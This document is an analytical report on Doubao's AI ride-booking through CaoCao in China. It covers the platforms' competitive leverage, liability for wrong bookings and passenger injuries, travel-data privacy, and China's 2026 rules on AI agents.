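Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, offered an explanation on the call: booking in Uber's app takes 50 seconds on average, and passengers can start about three-quarters of trips with one tap because the app already has the destination. Booking takes longer with an assistant that spends a minute processing the request and then opens the same app. Tony Xu, who runs DoorDash, thought outside agents might be better suited to purchases that need a lot of comparison, or to things customers hadn't yet thought of buying.

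These figures can't be used to estimate Doubao's orders. Doubao takes payment itself instead of sending users to another app, so it avoids one of the main obstacles in ChatGPT. But commuters in Beijing have as little reason as those in Chicago to start a conversation to book a ride. Uber's experience mostly weakens the idea that a popular assistant will attract many ride orders just by offering rides.

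### Does the assistant or the ride platform have the advantage?

An assistant that receives a passenger's request can decide which company gets the trip. 正见TrueView (2026), in *滴滴、千问、豆包的AI打车入口暗战*, argues that this control is what companies are really competing for, and that Didi had to build its own assistant, Xiaodi. If people ask an assistant for "a car" instead of opening Didi, Didi keeps its drivers but loses direct contact with passengers, which would make it harder to set its own prices or sell passengers anything else. TrueView compares this with what happened to Chinese banks when mobile payment apps took over their customers' daily transactions.

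Some evidence from hotel and tour booking shows that how well a service works can depend on the assistant. In July, the travel news site Skift connected Booking.com, Expedia and Viator to ChatGPT, which at first answered that it couldn't use them. Each worked after more prompting, according to Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026), and Claude had much less trouble. This looks like a fault rather than favouritism, but companies could still lose bookings because of it.

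Map apps have had similar power over ride companies for years, with very different effects on large and small ones. CaoCao came to rely on aggregators for 85% of its rides by value. Didi, which passengers know by name, remained the largest platform by far even as aggregators grew to handle a third of the market's orders. Assistants would probably affect the two companies as map apps have. Assistants would also compete mostly for existing passengers, because China had 539 million ride-hailing users in 2025, no more than the year before, according to 网经社 data in 巨潮WAVE's column.

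正见TrueView also expects ride-hailing to get people using AI assistants, as it did with mobile payments in 2014. On 7 February that year, during a subsidy war between taxi apps, passengers used WeChat to pay for more than 2 million of Didi's 2.62 million orders. But this is a poor precedent for the claim that ride companies lose out, since Didi emerged as the market leader. Subsidies also gave passengers a reason to change their habits, whereas in the only published comparison, Doubao was more expensive than CaoCao's own app.

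The argument for the ride platforms is that a request is useless if no car is available. 王 makes this point about rush hours and bad weather, and 正见TrueView concedes that assistants do nothing about shortages or surge pricing. Suppose 100 people near an office block want to leave at six o'clock in the rain and there are 60 free cars. Forty will have to wait, however well an assistant understands them. Having several suppliers gives Qwen an advantage over Doubao in finding its users one of the 60 cars, but it doesn't increase the number of cars. Some drivers also work for more than one platform, so users have less choice than the number of companies suggests.

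Platforms also decide who gets a car first. When cars are scarce, a platform could favour passengers who book through its own app, since it pays no commission on their rides. There is no evidence that CaoCao or Didi does this, but it would be hard for an assistant to detect.

Ride-hailing platforms don't have to depend on one assistant. In September 2026, CaoCao announced links with phone assistants from Honor and OPPO, as well as ByteDance's. It was already available on Huawei watches and through Xiaomi's phone assistant, according to 巨潮WAVE. CaoCao, Doubao's only ride supplier, then agreed to supply rides for the Qwen glasses made by Alibaba, Doubao's closest rival, according to 环球网's *曹操出行接入千问AI眼镜 推出AI打车服务* (2026). If ByteDance demanded a high commission, CaoCao could put more effort into the other assistants, though none of them is known to bring in many orders either.

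On present evidence, the ride-hailing platforms have the stronger position, and Didi's is much safer than CaoCao's. Assistants have little bargaining power until they bring in a meaningful share of passengers. Uber can refuse to let ChatGPT complete a booking because losing four rides would barely affect its business. The balance would change if assistants became as important as map apps are now, and smaller platforms would be affected first because they have fewer passengers of their own.

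Alibaba has less at stake in this dispute than the others because it owns the assistant, the map and the aggregator. It earns a commission on an Amap ride whether the passenger orders by chat or from the map. It still depends on other companies for drivers, but it works with many of them.

### How well placed is Doubao?

Chen Liteng, the 网经社 analyst, told 陆 in September that Doubao's strengths were its large number of users, its ability to understand ordinary language, the in-car controls it offers with CaoCao, and its connection to Douyin's local deals. Chen said its weaknesses were that it has no maps of its own, that its links to payment and membership schemes are weak, and that people don't yet think of it when they need a car.

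Doubao's clearest advantage over Qwen is its audience, since it had more than twice as many monthly users in May. But most of Doubao's users live outside the three cities where the ride service is known to work. Its language ability is less of an advantage, because Qwen and Xiaodi can also handle complicated requests. The in-car controls are more unusual, though CaoCao could offer them through other assistants.

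Doubao's connection to Douyin is harder for other companies to copy. Didi, for example, has no short-video app to offer deals at restaurants that people would then need a car to reach. Alibaba comes closest, since it can combine rides with its own food, travel and shopping services.

The lack of maps is a handicap for booking rides. If Doubao keeps sending drivers to the wrong side of a station, ByteDance has to ask CaoCao or a map company to fix it, while Alibaba can correct the location itself in Amap. People also use map apps when they are working out how to get somewhere, which may be why they think of Amap for a car before Doubao.

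Payment and membership should be easier to improve. Alexa+ charges the passenger's existing account with the ride company, so any membership benefits presumably still apply. ByteDance could let people link their CaoCao accounts to Doubao in the same way, if CaoCao agreed to honour its benefits there.

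## Who is responsible when a booking goes wrong?

CaoCao carries most of the legal responsibility for a ride booked in Doubao, because Chinese rules treat the ride-hailing platform as the carrier whichever app took the order. ByteDance's duties are less clear because they depend partly on whether Doubao counts as an aggregator, and there is no known ruling on that. A user who taps "confirm" accepts the trip shown on the screen, but keeps the right to a safe ride and doesn't agree to every later use of their data.

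No lawsuit over a Doubao ride is publicly known either, so the best guides are general laws and rulings about other companies. The terms of service can add details, such as cancellation fees, but under China's Civil Code they can't exempt a company from liability for injuring someone.

### Does Doubao count as an aggregator?

In April 2023 five government bodies, including the transport ministry, issued a notice on aggregators. It defines an aggregator as a platform that works with ride-hailing companies, deals with passengers, matches supply with demand and provides the ride service jointly with those companies. Draft local rules from Jingdezhen, a city in Jiangxi province, use the same definition. The definition sets no minimum number of suppliers, and the Chinese term for "ride-hailing platform company" could be singular or plural.

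Doubao seems to fit the definition of an aggregator, since it takes passengers' requests and passes them to CaoCao. But 湖南日报 (2023) described aggregators as a "platform of platforms" that lets people call cars from many companies at once. Doubao has only one supplier, so it looks more like another booking channel for CaoCao. The broader definition is probably better, because passengers need someone to check the supplier's licence just as much when there is only one supplier.

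Doubao isn't on the ministry's monthly lists of aggregators, such as the one for July in 中新经纬's *截至7月底全国402家网约车平台公司取得经营许可* (2026), but it could still be an aggregator, because the ministry may not list services with few orders.

If Doubao is an aggregator, ByteDance must check that CaoCao has a licence in each city where Doubao offers its cars. It must also show passengers CaoCao's company name, its licence and a way to complain, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Notice on Regulating the Management of Online Car-hailing Aggregation Platforms*. The ministry's 2022 data rules would require ByteDance to report order data. ByteDance would not be allowed to dispatch cars, manage drivers or interfere in CaoCao's pricing, for example by telling it what to charge Doubao users. It could presumably charge a commission, since other aggregators do.

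Either way, the transport ministry's basic rules forbid any company from connecting passengers with unlicensed cars or drivers. The ministry amended these rules in 2019 and 2022, and the Jingdezhen draft still cites the 2022 version.

The division of duties is not fully settled even for established aggregators. In November 2026, 西部网, a news site in Shaanxi province, discussed a draft city regulation meant partly to clarify aggregators' responsibilities.

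### The car goes to the wrong place

Suppose a user is going to a restaurant in Wudaokou, but Doubao sets the destination to a metro exit and the user confirms without noticing. If the driver goes to that exit, CaoCao has provided the ride the user ordered and can charge for it. Under the E-commerce Law of 2018, a contract normally forms when the user submits the order, though the seller must first give the user a chance to correct mistakes. A screen that shows the destination and lets the user change it probably meets that requirement.

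The user could ask a court to cancel the contract on the ground that it rested on a serious misunderstanding. That would be difficult after the ride, and hardly worth the trouble for a fare of 17.6 yuan, the estimate in Zhidongxi's trial. In practice the user would depend on customer service for a refund.

The user has a much better case if they couldn't see the mistake. For example, Doubao might display the right restaurant but send CaoCao the coordinates of another branch. The user agreed to the trip on the screen, so tapping "confirm" can't reasonably make them responsible for a different one. CaoCao could say that it followed the order it received, in which case the claim would be against ByteDance. CaoCao couldn't say this if its own place search caused the error. Neither company has said which of them turns place names into coordinates, so the user would struggle to know whom to blame.

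Complaints can start with CaoCao, because the ministry requires ride-hailing platforms to run a complaints system and keep a log of each order and route. But the chat is in ByteDance's app, and finding the mistake may require both the chat and CaoCao's log. Chi Cheng, a lawyer at King & Wood Mallesons, argued at a seminar at Fudan University's law school that companies that make agents should keep complete logs of what the agents do (宁, 2026, *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？*).

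If the booking is right but the driver deliberately takes a detour, the AI did not cause the problem. Under the Civil Code, the passenger can refuse to pay the extra fare. Officials can fine the driver 50 to 200 yuan. They can also fine the platform 5,000 to 10,000 yuan if it failed to manage its drivers properly, or up to 30,000 yuan in serious cases. These fines go to the state, so the passenger still has to ask for a refund.

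When a booking goes wrong, the passenger can also lose far more than the fare. For example, a passenger who misses a train may have to buy another ticket for 500 yuan. The Civil Code limits a claim for breach of contract to losses the other side could have foreseen. If the passenger told Doubao about the train but CaoCao received only the pickup and drop-off points, ByteDance could have foreseen a loss that CaoCao could not. Whether ByteDance owes the user anything when its model misinterprets a request is a separate question, which the ride-hailing rules don't address.

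#### What if nobody pressed "confirm"?

The confirmation tap avoids the harder question of whether an order that an agent places on its own binds the user. Bao Dingyurui, a law scholar at Renmin University, suggested at the Fudan seminar that the law should treat what an agent communicates on a user's instructions as coming from the user. There could be exceptions for public safety and for major personal or property interests.

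Li Shigang, a law professor at Fudan, objected that people disagree widely about what counts as "major", and that vague exceptions would make transactions less reliable. A car ride is hard to classify because it costs little, but the passenger's physical safety depends on it. Under Bao's rule, a user who says "get me a car home" would probably be bound by an ordinary booking. It is less clear that they would be bound if the agent chose a car at three times the usual price.

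### The passenger is hurt

The ministry's rules make the ride-hailing platform liable as the carrier and require it to buy carrier's liability insurance for passengers. Under the Civil Code, a carrier must compensate a passenger injured during the trip even if it did nothing wrong. It is not liable if the injury came from the passenger's own health, or if it proves that the passenger caused the injury deliberately or through gross negligence. CaoCao is therefore the obvious company for a passenger hurt in a crash to claim against.

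The carrier pays for a passenger's damaged belongings only if it was at fault. A court in Fuzhou applied this principle in the case of a passenger whose glasses broke when the driver braked hard, according to 法治日报's *网约车急刹撞断乘客眼镜被索赔1733元* (2026). The driver said he was avoiding a pedestrian, but the dashcam showed he had set off without reminding the passenger to fasten her seat belt or checking that she was settled.

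Collecting compensation can be harder than the rules suggest. 人民网 reported in July 2026 that some platforms deny liability by saying they merely cooperate with the driver or fleet, and that some insurers refuse to pay because the owner used a private car for business. Insurance can also be too small to cover the damage. DoNews reported in October that a car with only compulsory insurance, working for the platform T3, had hit an Aston Martin worth over 5 million yuan.

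#### Two deaths and two unlicensed drivers

Two rulings reported in October 2026 show how courts divide the blame. In Nanning, a man with a fever became critically ill during treatment, and his family ordered a car to take him to another hospital. The driver, afraid the man would vomit, made them get out at the roadside. An ambulance took the man to hospital, where he died that evening of severe pneumonia. The family sued the hospital, the platform and the driver for more than 960,000 yuan. The court ordered the driver to pay 8,000 yuan and the platform 5,000, as 凤凰网 reported.

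The awards came to less than 1.4% of the claim. The court found that illness was the main cause of death and that the family was also seriously at fault, because they had refused hospital admission three times and had not told the driver how ill the man was. The platform had to pay because it had sent an unlicensed driver. It was liable only for its own share, so the family could not collect the driver's 8,000 yuan from the platform.

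A Doubao user could easily make the same mistake as that family. They might tell the assistant that a relative is very ill and assume the driver will know, but the driver will know only if Doubao includes this in the order and CaoCao passes it on. In an emergency like this, Doubao ought to suggest an ambulance. No published trial has tested whether it does.

The other ruling came from Hangzhou, one of the cities in the Doubao launch. A driver stopped where stopping was banned, and the passenger opened the door without looking and hit a passing electric bicycle. The rider died. Insurers had to pay 1 million yuan, and the court divided the remaining 400,000 or so among the driver, the passenger and the platform according to fault, 杭州网 reported. The court considered the driver more at fault than the passenger because he had chosen a bad place to stop and given no warning.

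Responsibility could be harder to assign when the assistant picks the drop-off point. If Doubao sent a car to a no-stopping zone, the driver would still have to find a legal place to stop. ByteDance might share the blame if it knew the point was dangerous and kept suggesting it, but there is no known ruling on that argument.

The driver lacked the required permit in both cases. The risk is relevant to Doubao because of Beijing's poor record on permits.

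#### When does the app have to pay?

An aggregator usually owes an injured passenger much less than the platform does. The transport ministry had seemed to want more from aggregators in 2022, when it told 11 companies, including Amap, to share responsibility with their fleet partners and pay for passengers' losses first, according to TechNode's *Chinese regulator slams major ride hailers over safety issues* (2022). Paying first means compensating the passenger right away and recovering the money later from whoever was at fault.

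The 2023 notice relies on consumer law, which requires an aggregator to pay first if it can't give the passenger the platform's real name, address and contact details, or if it has promised better protection than the platform offers. 湖南日报 quoted Yang Lixin, a law professor at Renmin University, as saying that aggregators provide only information because they don't assign drivers, set prices or charge for transport. So if Doubao clearly names CaoCao and makes no extra promises, ByteDance will rarely have to pay first.

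ByteDance could still be liable for its own failures. Under the E-commerce Law, a platform that knows or should know that a seller is harming consumers, and does nothing, shares liability with the seller. Chengdu's ride-hailing rules apply the same idea to apps that pass on orders. If ByteDance ignored reports from many Doubao users about the same dangerous driver, a passenger later injured by that driver would have a reasonable claim against the company.

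Licence checks could also fail, although it is debatable how far they must go. The notice requires the platform, drivers and cars to have permits. Tan Yuan, a law professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks the platform should check the driver and car permits, since the notice bars aggregators from managing drivers. That seems right in practice, because ByteDance can check CaoCao's licence once for each city but can't inspect every car.

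Some cities are making the division of responsibility clearer. In August 2026, 凤凰网 reported that Ningbo, in the same province as Hangzhou, had revised its rules to require ride-hailing platforms to compensate passengers first after an accident and aggregators to check licences. Ningbo isn't one of the Doubao launch cities, but Hangzhou or Suzhou could adopt similar rules.

### Who may keep and reuse the travel history?

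A list of someone's rides can show where they live, which clinic they visit and when their home is empty. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 therefore treats a person's movements as sensitive information. A company must have a specific purpose and a real need to handle this information. If it relies on consent, the user must give that consent separately from accepting the general terms.

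The ministry's rules require CaoCao to keep ride data for at least two years, so it may be unable to delete last month's trips if a user asks. In that case, the privacy law lets the company keep storing the data securely but not use it for anything else. Deleting the conversation in Doubao would not remove CaoCao's copy of the ride.

The two-year rule covers ride-hailing platforms, so it doesn't clearly apply to ByteDance. But if Doubao counts as an e-commerce platform, ByteDance must keep transaction records for at least three years. Those records would include the order and the payment, but the requirement would not justify keeping the whole conversation that led to them.

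CaoCao may want to save a passenger's preference for a car at 22 degrees, and ByteDance may want to use the data to suggest restaurants near places the user often visits. The ministry's rules forbid platforms from using passengers' information for other business without their express consent. Saving the temperature for the next ride is probably part of the same service, but using the route to advertise restaurants isn't. ByteDance would need a basis in the privacy law for its own uses, and permission to read the phone's location for one booking is unlikely to cover keeping a lasting profile of the user.

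Sharing trip data is more awkward. ByteDance has to send CaoCao the pickup point, and a user who asks for a car has little reason to object. But the ministry's rules also bar a ride-hailing platform from giving a passenger's or driver's location or route to anyone but the authorities. Read literally, that could stop CaoCao from sending Doubao the car's live position. In 2021 regulators issued a looser statement that banned sharing users' information without their consent, according to gov.cn. Aggregators also need some trip data to work, and the 2023 notice clearly allows them to operate. So CaoCao can probably share what Doubao needs to show the current ride, but the case for sending ByteDance months of past journeys is much weaker.

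A user can also book a car for a friend, which gives both companies the address of someone who may never have opened Doubao. The ministry's rules protect the passenger as well as the person who books, so the user's tap on "confirm" can't count as the friend's consent to other uses of that address.

The ride-hailing rules set fines of 2,000 to 10,000 yuan for misusing or leaking passengers' information, which would be negligible for CaoCao. But the privacy law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue for serious violations.

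### Should an app be able to refuse a user's agent?

The Doubao phone assistant raised a different legal problem by operating other companies' apps on the screen. Under a principle that Chinese lawyers call double authorization (*shuangchong shouquan*), both the user and the app's owner must give permission. An opinion article in Yicai, *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026), traces the principle to court rulings on unfair competition, in which one company had taken users' data from another. The dispute in 2026 is over whether the principle should apply to every agent.

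Frost & Sullivan's *侵入式Agent产业治理白皮书* (2026) warns that agents which read the screen and simulate taps can leak private information, lose people's money and make it unclear who is responsible. It gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that deleted data by mistake after gaining extensive control of users' computers. An app may also be unable to tell a helpful agent from a thief who has stolen the account. When an agent takes a screenshot of a chat, the user's consent doesn't cover the other person's messages.

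Most speakers at the Fudan seminar opposed a general requirement for double authorization. They regarded an agent as the user's tool, so its actions count as the user's own. If a user may tap a button by hand, it seems odd that the same tap becomes illegal when software makes it. The Yicai opinion article adds that agents can help older and disabled people use difficult apps, and that asking thousands of app owners for permission, some of them competitors, would be impractical. Jiang Guoqiang and Mei Zhen, both lawyers, told the seminar that companies block agents mainly to protect their business, and that "security" is often only the public explanation.

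Amap's refusal matters for ride-hailing because its owner, Alibaba, promotes rides in its own assistant. If the user's permission were enough, someone with a Doubao phone could have the phone order a ride through Amap without Alibaba's approval.

Opponents of double authorization often cite Amazon's case against Perplexity, an American AI company whose browser can shop on Amazon for its users. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted a preliminary ban on the tool. 言 (2026), in *AI开放接入已成全球竞争规则*, emphasises the court's reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's servers. But the case concerned an American computer-crime law and has gone back to the lower court. The ruling also didn't stop Amazon from blocking other agents. Amazon shut out Meta's assistant Muse on 20 September, 13 days after its launch, according to 刘 (2026), in *Meta和豆包手机，都在解决一个世界性难题*.

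China's revised law on unfair competition can support either side. Since 2025 it has banned companies from obtaining a competitor's data by improper means, such as fraud or getting around technical protections. The Yicai opinion article notes that the ban targets bad conduct and doesn't require permission in advance. But if Amap blocks automated taps and an agent disguises its taps as human, Alibaba could argue that the agent is getting around a technical protection. TMTPOST has reported a decision in what it calls the first agent case and describes Chinese and American thinking as similar. However, one ruling would not bind other Chinese courts.

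At the seminar, Chi Cheng argued that courts should consider the benefit to users, the harm to competition and whether a gentler technical solution exists. He rejected both the view that getting around any block is illegal and the view that anything a user wants is legitimate. Under his approach, agents could handle low-risk jobs such as booking tickets, while users confirmed risky ones themselves. Ride-hailing would fit this well, since looking up prices is harmless and the user can approve the order with one tap.

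ByteDance's own protocol for the phone assistant leans towards the apps, though 张 doubts that an app developer's silence legally counts as consent.

#### Why CaoCao's link avoids most of this

Rides in the Doubao app don't depend on how this dispute ends, because both CaoCao and the user have consented. CaoCao agreed to supply the rides, presumably through an API, and the user asks for each one. Doubao therefore doesn't have to disguise itself as a person or get past a block. 刘 makes a similar point about Shopify, an e-commerce company that let Muse complete purchases in some of its merchants' shops after the two sides agreed on what the assistant could do.

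A contract also lets the companies decide in advance who pays for a wrong coordinate or a leaked address. It can't take away a passenger's legal rights, and it doesn't show that the user has agreed to other uses of their data. But requiring a contract limits users' choice, because Doubao can offer rides only from companies willing to sign one.

### China's 2026 rules on agents

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and other authorities issued national guidance on AI agents. It requires agents to do only what the user has authorised, according to 虎嗅网's *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026). It also calls for work on digital identities, permission controls and lawful payments for agents. In September a new version of China's AI safety framework listed the risks of agents separately, at each stage from design to shutdown.

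Doubao's confirmation screen fits the guidance on authorisation, as long as the order matches what the screen shows. Features that remember a user's habits could cause more trouble. A user who once chose a premium car for a trip with elderly parents has not authorised Doubao to order one every time.

On 24 August, China's state-backed payment association published the country's first payment guidelines for agents, under the guidance of the central bank. They include a "know your agent" mechanism and aim to prevent unauthorised transactions, according to Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026). Rides are a slightly awkward case because the user confirms an estimate and the final fare may be higher. That confirmation presumably covers a reasonable increase caused by traffic, but not a charge for a trip the user never took.

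These documents are guidance and industry standards, so they give an injured or overcharged passenger little to rely on in court. 虎嗅网 considers responsibility the least developed part of the system, behind identity and authorisation. More binding rules may follow, since the State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI law, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. For now, a passenger with a complaint about a Doubao ride must rely on transport, consumer and privacy laws written before assistants could order cars.
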